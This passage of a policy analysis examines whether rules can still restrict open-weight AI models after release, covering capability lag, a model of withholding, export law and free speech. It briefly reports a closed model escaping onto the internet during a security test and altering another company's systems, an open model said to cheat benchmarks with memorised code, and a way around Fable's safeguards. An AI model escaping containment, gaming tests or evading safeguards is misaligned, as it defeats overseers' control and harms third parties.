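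MacCarthy's argument is therefore much stronger for people who are tempted to misuse a model than for people who are determined to. He mentions Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct. An amateur might never ask such a question if it first required renting a server and searching obscure archives for the weights.

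### Rules on use

Rules on how a model is used avoid the problem of copied weights. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, added to the AI Act by an amendment that took effect in July, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers an app whatever model the app uses, so it remains useful despite the spread of Stable Diffusion and its derivatives.

The app's maker is usually easier to pursue than the model's, because it has to advertise, take payments and often appear in an app store. It sells to people who could not set up an image model themselves. A rule on apps would not reach people who can, although laws against sharing such images would still apply to them.

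Rules on use also leave the supply of models intact. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for code words that refer to models that make abusive images, and found more than 29,000 results. Many must be innocent, since "realistic" and "girl" were among the search terms, and the paper does not treat the total as a count of abusive models. It holds the distribution platforms principally responsible for how easily people can get such models. Hugging Face removed some or all of the content of users whom journalists had identified in an earlier investigation, but most of those users still seem to have accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

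The EU ban is a few days old, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Going by its title, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that an older form of the same trade withstood regulation. But a rule on apps can keep working as models change, whereas a ban on one model's weights loses most of its value once a better substitute appears.

### Commercial use, mass misuse and determined attackers

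A late ban on K3 would work well against commercial use. The hosts are few and known, the large ones have signed contracts, and companies with auditors do not usually run banned software. A government that wanted to deny Moonshot its American income, or keep Chinese models out of banks and power grids, could largely succeed even now. The burden would fall on these law-abiding companies, so the ban would need a justification other than preventing crime.

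How much a ban would reduce mass misuse, such as fraud, harassment and sexual deepfakes, depends on the size of the model. Most people who would casually misuse K3 need a host to run it, and a ban would make the convenient hosts unavailable. Removing a model that fits on a home graphics card from the main sites would still deter some people, but nobody has measured how many. Banning ready-made tools would probably prevent more of this harm, because it would affect people who cannot work with weights at all. A government can combine such a ban with removing models from hosting sites.

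A late ban achieves very little against a few determined attackers. They can use a foreign host, rent processors under another name, or choose a different model good enough for their purpose. K3's hardware needs would slow the poorest of them, and careful checks on who rents large clusters might catch a few more. The ban would barely hinder a state's intelligence service. If the danger is that one skilled group could do catastrophic damage with K3, the last good chance to prevent that was before 27 July 2026.

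## Whether one release defeats rules on the next model

Kimi K3's release cannot be undone, but a rule may cover models that nobody has published yet. Whether the release weakens such a rule depends on whether models already out, or soon to come from elsewhere, are enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. People often skip this question. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi parodies them as arguing that since the genie is out of the bottle, developers should "release the bigger genie".

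### When an old release matters to a new rule

An old release matters most when it is enough to cause a given harm. People already use Stable Diffusion and its derivatives to make sexual images of real people, so a rule against publishing a better image generator would do little for the current victims. The rule might still prevent harms that require a better model, so officials have to assess each harm separately.

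Someone may also make an old model dangerous by training it further. But cheap training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, so an old release undermines the new rule mainly if the model was already close to the dangerous level.

Published weights also help people build other models, as Anysphere did when it based Cursor's coding model on Kimi. A developer who starts from K3 saves the cost of reaching K3's level but still has to pay for any further improvement. The saving is large for a developer who is catching up, but probably small for one trying to pass the best closed models.

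### How far behind open models are

The capability lag is how long it takes for a capability of the best closed models to appear in open-weight ones. Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending partly on what the researchers measured and when.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' general ability using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In Raschka's data, the lag at release has not narrowed steadily. It was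 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

The research group Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* reports that on 16 October, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the group's index of hacking skills. The best closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

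*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses the institute's own hacking tests to compare open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Other tests require a model to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One is a 32-step attack on a company with some 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

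AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders of a real company. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. Its American counterpart, CAISI, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

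Benchmarks can also overstate how good open models are. Raschka's index puts K3 95 days behind, but thezvi guessed six months, reasoning that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. The headline figures also apply only if someone else runs the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer hardware match the best closed ones within a year, so someone working alone at home may wait much longer than a well-funded company.

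### How fast a released model falls behind

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was 31 points ahead of it. By Raschka's measure, a published model falls another day behind each day, and only a better open-weight release can reset the count.

Researchers can also measure progress by how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete in half its attempts. Lyptus Research estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months for offensive hacking since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by about the same period, according to The Decoder. An open model can therefore handle attacks about half as long at release as the best closed model can. If the trend continued for another year, the same open model would handle attacks about a ninth as long as the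 best closed model could by then.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more favourable estimate for open models. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, fitted trends to data on general tasks and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also found that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. That is a long extrapolation, and Raschka's figures do not yet show the gap closing.

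Open models can now do roughly what the best closed models could do some months ago, so the newest capabilities are not yet openly available. A rule on the next release can still restrict them, though open models may catch up one day.

However, a model keeps its abilities as it falls behind. One that can break into an unpatched router today will still be able to do so in 2030 if nobody has patched the router. The lag therefore protects people only if their defences improve in the meantime.

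### How much delay a rule can gain

Withholding a model delays misuse only until a substitute good enough for the particular harm arrives. The delay runs from the day the developer would have published the weights to the day another developer, whom the rule does not bind, publishes such a substitute. The capability lag does not measure this delay directly.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. If an American rule had stopped it, anyone could still have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which had been out for nearly four weeks and had a higher score. The rule would not have delayed the spread of dangerous abilities unless Ergo is better at some dangerous task or easier to run. If Beijing had stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, no open-weight model would have matched it on Raschka's index a month later. For now, Chinese restrictions on publication could delay the spread of general ability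 more than American ones.

Anthropic's limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview kept one of its hacking skills from the public for about four months, until Z.AI released a substitute. Anthropic limited access in April 2026. AISI says the model brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but said in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

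GLM-5.3 is probably a worse substitute than this benchmark suggests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued for stricter rules on such models, and Epoch AI's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further back. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorised code, so this does not necessarily distort comparisons with them.

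### A model of withholding

A delay can also hold back the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that has finished an AI system with both harmful and protective uses. The laboratory can offer the system only through a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions.

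If a laboratory withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals might steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release instead. Defenders can also look for substitutes, but they often have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers usually act only when access is easy.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders find a substitute at constant rates, λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub>, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

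Withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. Commey discounts later access at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. The discounted time that a group has a substitute is then λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of a little over two months.

Publication gives everyone the capability at once, so it adds most for those who would have waited longest. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, the gain from publication after time *t* is the capability's usefulness multiplied by e<sup>−λt</sup>. After a year, the gain is 39% of the capability's full value for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders. Opportunists gain almost all of it, since they had almost no other way to get the capability.

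Commey compares the policies by adding up the discounted benefits of each, then subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty, *I*, for irreversibility. *I* covers expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights, while ordinary misuse counts as a continuing harm. The baseline sets *I* at 0.38 for publication with safeguards, 0.52 for publication with minimal restrictions and zero for controlled access. Other runs also give controlled access a penalty, because a controlled service can suffer permanent losses, for instance if someone breaks into the provider.

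In a simplified version, publication can be better than control if adversaries find a substitute fast enough. Let *A* be the advantage of control if adversaries never found a substitute, and let θ be *A* divided by all the harm they could do if they had the capability from the start. Publication is better when the substitution rate λ<sub>S</sub> exceeds ρθ / (1 − θ). When θ is one half, the threshold is 0.35 a year, or an average wait of nearly three years for a substitute. If θ is one or more, control is better however fast adversaries find a substitute. A large irreversibility cost or a lot of casual misuse can raise θ to that level.

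In Commey's full model, the best policy at the baseline values was to give defenders access for 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately was nearly as good, and permanent control was clearly worse. But when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. Control was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter.

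These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Control's share rises from 7.7% with the narrowest set of ranges to 32.3% with the widest. Nobody has measured the two rates, which are how much misuse easy access would add and how quickly defenders turn access into protection. The size of *I* is also an assumption, so the model can show what follows from each view of how bad an irreversible release would be, but not which view is correct.

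Commey's assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently fits open weights poorly. If the substitute is another open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day, so withholding the first model delays them equally. Some adversaries will still have stolen or distilled something earlier. Commey also studies a single laboratory's choice, whereas a rule that binds several developers would slow the arrival of substitutes.

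### Two months against twelve

Suppose a rule stops a developer from openly releasing a model that finds and exploits software flaws, though selected defenders can use it through a hosted service. If there is no other way to get the capability, the rule delays open access to it until a developer outside the rule publishes an equally good model, which might take two months or twelve.

Suppose also that an open release would at first cause 10 units of harm a month, and that the harm shrinks as defenders fix their systems, which takes them 4.8 months on average (Commey's baseline for selected defenders). Publication on the first day would then cause 48 units of harm in total. A delay of *d* months avoids 48 × (1 − e<sup>−d/4.8</sup>) of those units. Under the rule, lawful users lose 2 units a month because they cannot build on the model, and defenders outside the selected group lose 1 unit a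 month. The table also covers the case where defences never improve.

| Units of harm or cost | Substitute after 2 months | Substitute after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if defenders fix their systems | 16.4 | 44.1 |
| Harm avoided if defences do not improve | 20 | 120 |
| Cost to lawful users and excluded defenders | 6 | 36 |
| Net gain if defenders fix their systems | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Net gain if defences do not improve | 14 | 84 |

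If defenders fix their systems, the short delay is slightly better than the long one, because most of the danger comes in the first months while the burden on lawful users stays the same every month. After nearly six months, each further month does more harm than good, and the government would do better to lift the rule.

Lawful users also lose little from a short delay, because they can switch to the substitute when it arrives. A two-month effect is therefore an objection to a rule only if the rule has a large fixed cost, such as setting up a testing agency. If that cost exceeded about 10 units, the two-month delay alone would not justify it, though the agency could go on to test other models.

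Other assumptions would change the result. If lawful users lost 12 units a month instead of 2, the rule would do more harm than good in every case in the table. Sophisticated adversaries might also obtain the capability before the substitute is public. Commey has a formula for the chance that a selected defender finishes protecting a system before that happens and before public release. If μ is the defenders' rate and τ the length of the delay, it is

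μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

With Commey's baseline rates, the chance is 32% for a two-month delay and 70% for a twelve-month delay. Without theft and the adversaries' other routes, it would be 34% and 92%, so these routes lower the chance much more for a long delay than for a short one.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Some people think a delay of a few months is too short to matter. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in The Next Web, quotes Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If a hospital needs two years on average to protect itself, the chance that it has finished is 8% after two months and 39% after twelve. This supports a longer delay, or helping hospitals, more than it supports publishing the model now. Papadatos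 also thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

AISI takes the more hopeful view that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, though it calls the window short. Anthropic and OpenAI have given leading security firms and researchers early access to their strongest hacking models so they can find flaws in widely used open-source software first. In July 2026 the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren reports that researchers probably found them with AI, though nobody has confirmed it. One fix can protect every organisation that installs it, so a few months of work by a few experts may help many people.

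But an update protects users only after it reaches them. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet sent them to users, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Defenders who use a delay to find flaws faster than they can ship fixes may therefore put users at more risk for a while.

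Withholding models also does defenders some harm. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse its July break-in because closed models refused to handle the material. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. But GLM-5.2 was already public and, by AISI's measure, months behind the best closed models. A rule on the next release would not have taken it away. The continued availability of older models makes a rule less effective, but also less harmful to defenders. To reduce the harm further, Commey suggests that organisations running critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own machines, and that providers could let identified responders use hosted models without the usual refusals in an emergency.

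### Cyber and biological risks

In cybersecurity, substitutes for a restricted model take months to arrive, and many software flaws take months to fix. A rule that binds only some developers can therefore still be worthwhile if defenders use that time to fix flaws. The rule becomes less valuable as they do so, and a permanent ban would deprive them of a useful tool.

Less is known about the lag in biology. AISI warns against applying its figures to other capabilities, and the indexes that Raschka and Epoch AI use measure either general ability or hacking. The biological lag could be longer if open-weight developers keep hazardous material out of their training data, since a model could then write code as well as its rivals but know little about making a virus. However, one capable developer that left this material in would be enough to shorten the lag.

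Developing and distributing a vaccine against an unknown virus takes years, as Amodei argued, so a few months would not be enough. They might be enough to tighten controls on dangerous materials and laboratories, but defences would not improve much overall during a short delay, as in the second row of the table. A month of delay then prevents as much harm at the end of the year as at the beginning. The delay itself probably also does less harm, because few businesses need a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus. And a single successful attack could kill so many people that the irreversibility cost might outweigh everything else in Commey's formula.

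This makes a long delay far more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity, but a rule cannot produce one if a developer it doesn't cover soon publishes a substitute. If the substitute appears after two months, the rule prevents two months of risk and gives little protection afterwards. A national rule on hacking tools can help quickly by giving programmers time to repair software, while the value of a rule on biological capabilities depends much more on how many of the world's leading developers it binds.

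## Laws that exempt what is already public

A published model can also fall outside a rule because the law exempts what is already public. Officials might then have nothing to enforce even if they know who hosts the model. The clearest examples are in American export law.

### The exclusion of published material

The Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, are the main American rules on sending commercial goods, software and technology abroad. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Ways of publishing include libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone may buy, and public websites.

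Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the exclusion reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. A scientist who posts a paper online does not need a licence just because foreigners can read it.

The phrase about restrictions may matter for AI models. Weights released under Apache 2.0 easily fit the definition because anyone may pass the files on. Kimi K3's licence requires large resellers to sign a contract with Moonshot, and Llama's excludes the biggest companies. A government lawyer could argue that weights under these two licences are not fully "published", though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

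### The January 2025 rule on weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any other country if training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Exporters didn't need the licence for 18 listed countries, mostly allies, if the recipient met security conditions. For most other destinations, the bureau would presume that applications should be denied. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's abilities permanently. Foreign customers could still use the models through an API.

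The bureau left out open-weight models for two reasons. The first was the general exclusion, which a note to the new rule cites. The second was that it judged their benefits to outweigh their risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and thought the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It mentioned benefits to small groups that study AI safety and small firms that build translation software.

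The bureau also argued that it was too late to control models below 10<sup>26</sup>. It set the threshold there because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them "would be ineffective".

An American company that wanted to keep its weights in an Indian firm's guarded data centre would have needed a licence, which it probably would not have got. Because of the exclusion, the same company could have posted the weights on the internet without a licence, for the Indian firm and everybody else to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for covering only a narrow class of models and leaving out most open-source development. Another Just Security article opposes export controls on open models and predicts that they would be porous. It proposes that officials assess each model's risk and use that assessment to decide how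 the developer should release it.

### How a release would have shrunk the rule

The rule's threshold could also rise. Under its second note, a closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Call that number *N*. The bureau would estimate it from the most efficient published training methods and an average of widely used benchmarks. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if its training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least *N*. With invented figures, a release would have worked like this:

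1. Matching the best published model takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>.
2. A developer publishes a stronger model, which would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match. The threshold rises to that number, and closed models trained with between one and three times 10<sup>26</sup> operations no longer need a licence.
3. The allowance for derivatives grows as well. A developer could train a published model further and keep the result exempt, up to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> added operations or a quarter of *N*, whichever was higher. The limit rises to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.
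4. Researchers publish a better method that could match the model with only 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold stays where it is, because the note specifies that *N* should not fall as algorithms improve.
5. The next strong release raises the threshold again.

The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free. This premise about substitutes is often correct, but an average of benchmarks can hide differences that matter. A closed model might score lower overall than the best open one and still be better at finding software flaws.

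The wording also exempted more models than this reason supports. The bureau's explanation refers to closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares training operations. The bureau wrote that closed developers have private methods that produce more ability from the same computation. A closed model trained with fewer than *N* operations could therefore be stronger than every published model and still be exempt. Because *N* could not fall, this gap would have widened as methods improved.

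Another provision favoured published models in distillation. If more than a tenth of a new model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer sometimes had to count the operations used to train that other model too, but not if that model's weights were public.

The note did not require the published model to be American. A Chinese company could have narrowed an American control by posting weights that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match. Keeping its training method secret would have raised the threshold further, because the bureau would have had to base its estimate on less efficient methods.

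This never happened, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that officials had been told not to enforce it, although the formal notice had not yet appeared and the text still stood. Had the rule survived, each strong open-weight release would have automatically narrowed the control, whatever the developer intended, unless the bureau rewrote the note.

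### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same regulations against Anthropic, which kept its weights private. According to the Harvard essay, the letter of 12 June was an "is informed" notice, which lets the bureau confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it.

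Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method find a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and it objected to recalling a product for that reason. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

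The legal basis for the order is doubtful. The export rules apply to a "release" of technology, and someone who sends a question to Fable never receives its weights or code. The Harvard essay notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, but suggests that Commerce might respond by citing the risk of distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June disputes that access is a release.

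The essay also considers the exclusion of published material a plausible defence for Anthropic, because Fable was so widely available. That argument seems weak, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none could download it and pass it on. The defence would be far stronger for a developer that had posted its weights under a permissive licence. Commerce could order Anthropic to stop serving Fable because Anthropic still controlled it. If the weights had been public, the same regulations would probably not have applied to them, even on an American hosting site that could easily have deleted them.

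The exclusion does not cover sanctions, which rest on a different statute. That statute has its own exception, the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using it to restrict "informational materials". If weights count as such materials, the exception could protect Americans who download a sanctioned Chinese developer's model. The June lawsuit makes a similar argument about Fable, so a court may have to consider what counts as informational materials.

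### The review that reportedly leaves out open models

The order to Anthropic came days after President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review of advanced models before release. On 4 August, officials described the resulting framework to industry staff at the White House. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It also has a clause stating that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

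The report gives a fairly firm account of what officials told companies that day. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) gave a similar account from its own sources, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* added that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too. But these accounts rely on unnamed people and concern the same briefings, and the White House did not plan to publish the text. The exemption may also be temporary, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

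Officials may have had reasons for the exclusion other than thinking that testing open models was futile. The framework depends on companies that want the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that", according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Limits on Chinese models were part of a separate negotiation over access and government purchasing. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. If he is right, open-weight developers won the exclusion partly through lobbying, much as Mistral's allies won concessions in Brussels.

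### Whether the exemptions reward publication

Under the framework, a developer of a closed model may hand it to the government for up to 30 days. During that time, Axios reported, the company must limit its own employees' access, store the model securely and log who uses it. The framework excludes open-weight models, and Fortune noted that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

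This reward is too small to make OpenAI or Anthropic give away a flagship model, because they would lose far more by doing that than by waiting a month. It could matter to a company that already publishes some models and sells others, and MacCarthy uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting that plan exempt the model from the same testing.

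Six days after the White House briefing, Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. The timing is suggestive, and the exemption may have made the decision slightly easier, but it probably did not cause it. Zuckerberg's campaign for open models had begun in July, and his proposal to show the government early versions of new models is odd for someone trying to avoid a review.

Even if no developer releases weights to avoid regulation, the exemption directs scrutiny to the wrong models, because testing before release is most useful for weights that nobody can recall.

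The January 2025 rule created a stronger incentive to publish, since publishing a model's weights removed the need for a licence that the bureau would usually refuse. The rule did not apply for long enough to show whether anyone would publish for that reason. Beijing's draft export rules, which also exclude public technology, may provide a better test if they take effect.

### The AI Act's later deadline

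The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but under Article 111, developers of models that were on the European market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company could therefore gain two years by releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August.

Unlike the Act's open-source exemption, this clause applies to closed as well as open models, so developers benefit from releasing early whether or not the model is open. The clause also has an end date, so early release only postpones the duties.

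The delay may still benefit open-weight developers more. By August 2027 a closed model from 2025 will either have gone out of service or come under the full rules. An open-weight developer can write the missing documents and run the required tests by then, but that will change little for the copies people made in those two years.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The nearest precedents concern the export controls on encryption that had threatened the author of PGP. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a printed textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against him.

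Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had more success in court. In 1999 an appeals court panel in San Francisco held that encryption source code could be speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The panel found that the system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed too little supervision by the courts. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place.

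In 2000 the appeals court in Cincinnati sided with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for students. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the regulations were valid.

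These rulings support free publication of code less strongly than people often assume. The strongest opinion no longer has legal force, and the Cincinnati ruling concerned source code, which people write and read. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can read ideas in them the way a programmer can in code. A court could decide that weights are closer to a machine part than to speech. Defence lawyers would answer that weights are information researchers learn from studying, and that publishing information is ordinary speech.

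The government has long preferred to treat code as a kind of machine. According to a note in the export regulations, which the 2025 rule reprinted, officials control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any informational value. The same reasoning would suit a rule on weights. The Supreme Court may say more about such files if it takes Defense Distributed's case on printable guns.

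In October 2026, Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech, which Vagle considers unclear. In other licensing cases, courts have asked for clear standards, quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and that the government justify each refusal. A system with these features might survive even if a court later decided that weights are speech. It would also limit how long officials could delay a harmless model, which would answer part of the industry's complaint.

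Under speech law, a court is less likely to uphold a restraint on publishing information that is already public, because the restraint no longer protects anything. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A developer whose model matched one already in circulation could also argue that a restraint would protect nothing, but the government could respond by showing that the new model can do something dangerous that the old one cannot.

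### Restrictions that ignore circulation

The American export regulations exclude published material, with two exceptions. Encryption software remains covered after publication unless it meets further conditions on its source code. Files for making a gun also remain covered if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

Commerce added the gun exception in 2020, nearly seven years after Cody Wilson posted the Liberator files. The exception could not remove the copies already in circulation, but it allowed officials to require a licence from anyone who posted the files again. It covers only finished files for a complete gun or its frame or receiver, the part that the law treats as the firearm, and leaves general knowledge about gunmaking uncontrolled.

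A similar exception for AI weights would have to name weights in the section on published material, because a new control elsewhere in the regulations would stop applying once the weights were released. It would also need a threshold that does not rise automatically with the best open model. Officials could still take substitutes into account, but they would do so separately for each kind of harm, after finding that a published model makes the control useless.

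Lawmakers would also have to specify which acts they are restricting. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a release that was legal at the time, but Congress could still forbid companies to host or sell the model or its derivatives from a given date. A law that left private possession alone would avoid most of the enforcement problems that make a total ban look hopeless.

A law that covers only models published after it takes effect gives developers months of notice and a reason to publish before then. Tax authorities deal with this problem by applying some changes from the day they announce them. Legislators could similarly cover hosting of any model published after they introduce the bill, with a short grace period for businesses already using the model.

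The Commerce Department wrote the gun exception without a new act of Congress. An exception for weights would affect a much larger industry, and a court might doubt that Congress had given the department that power. A statute would be safer, but it would take longer, and developers could keep publishing weights in the meantime.
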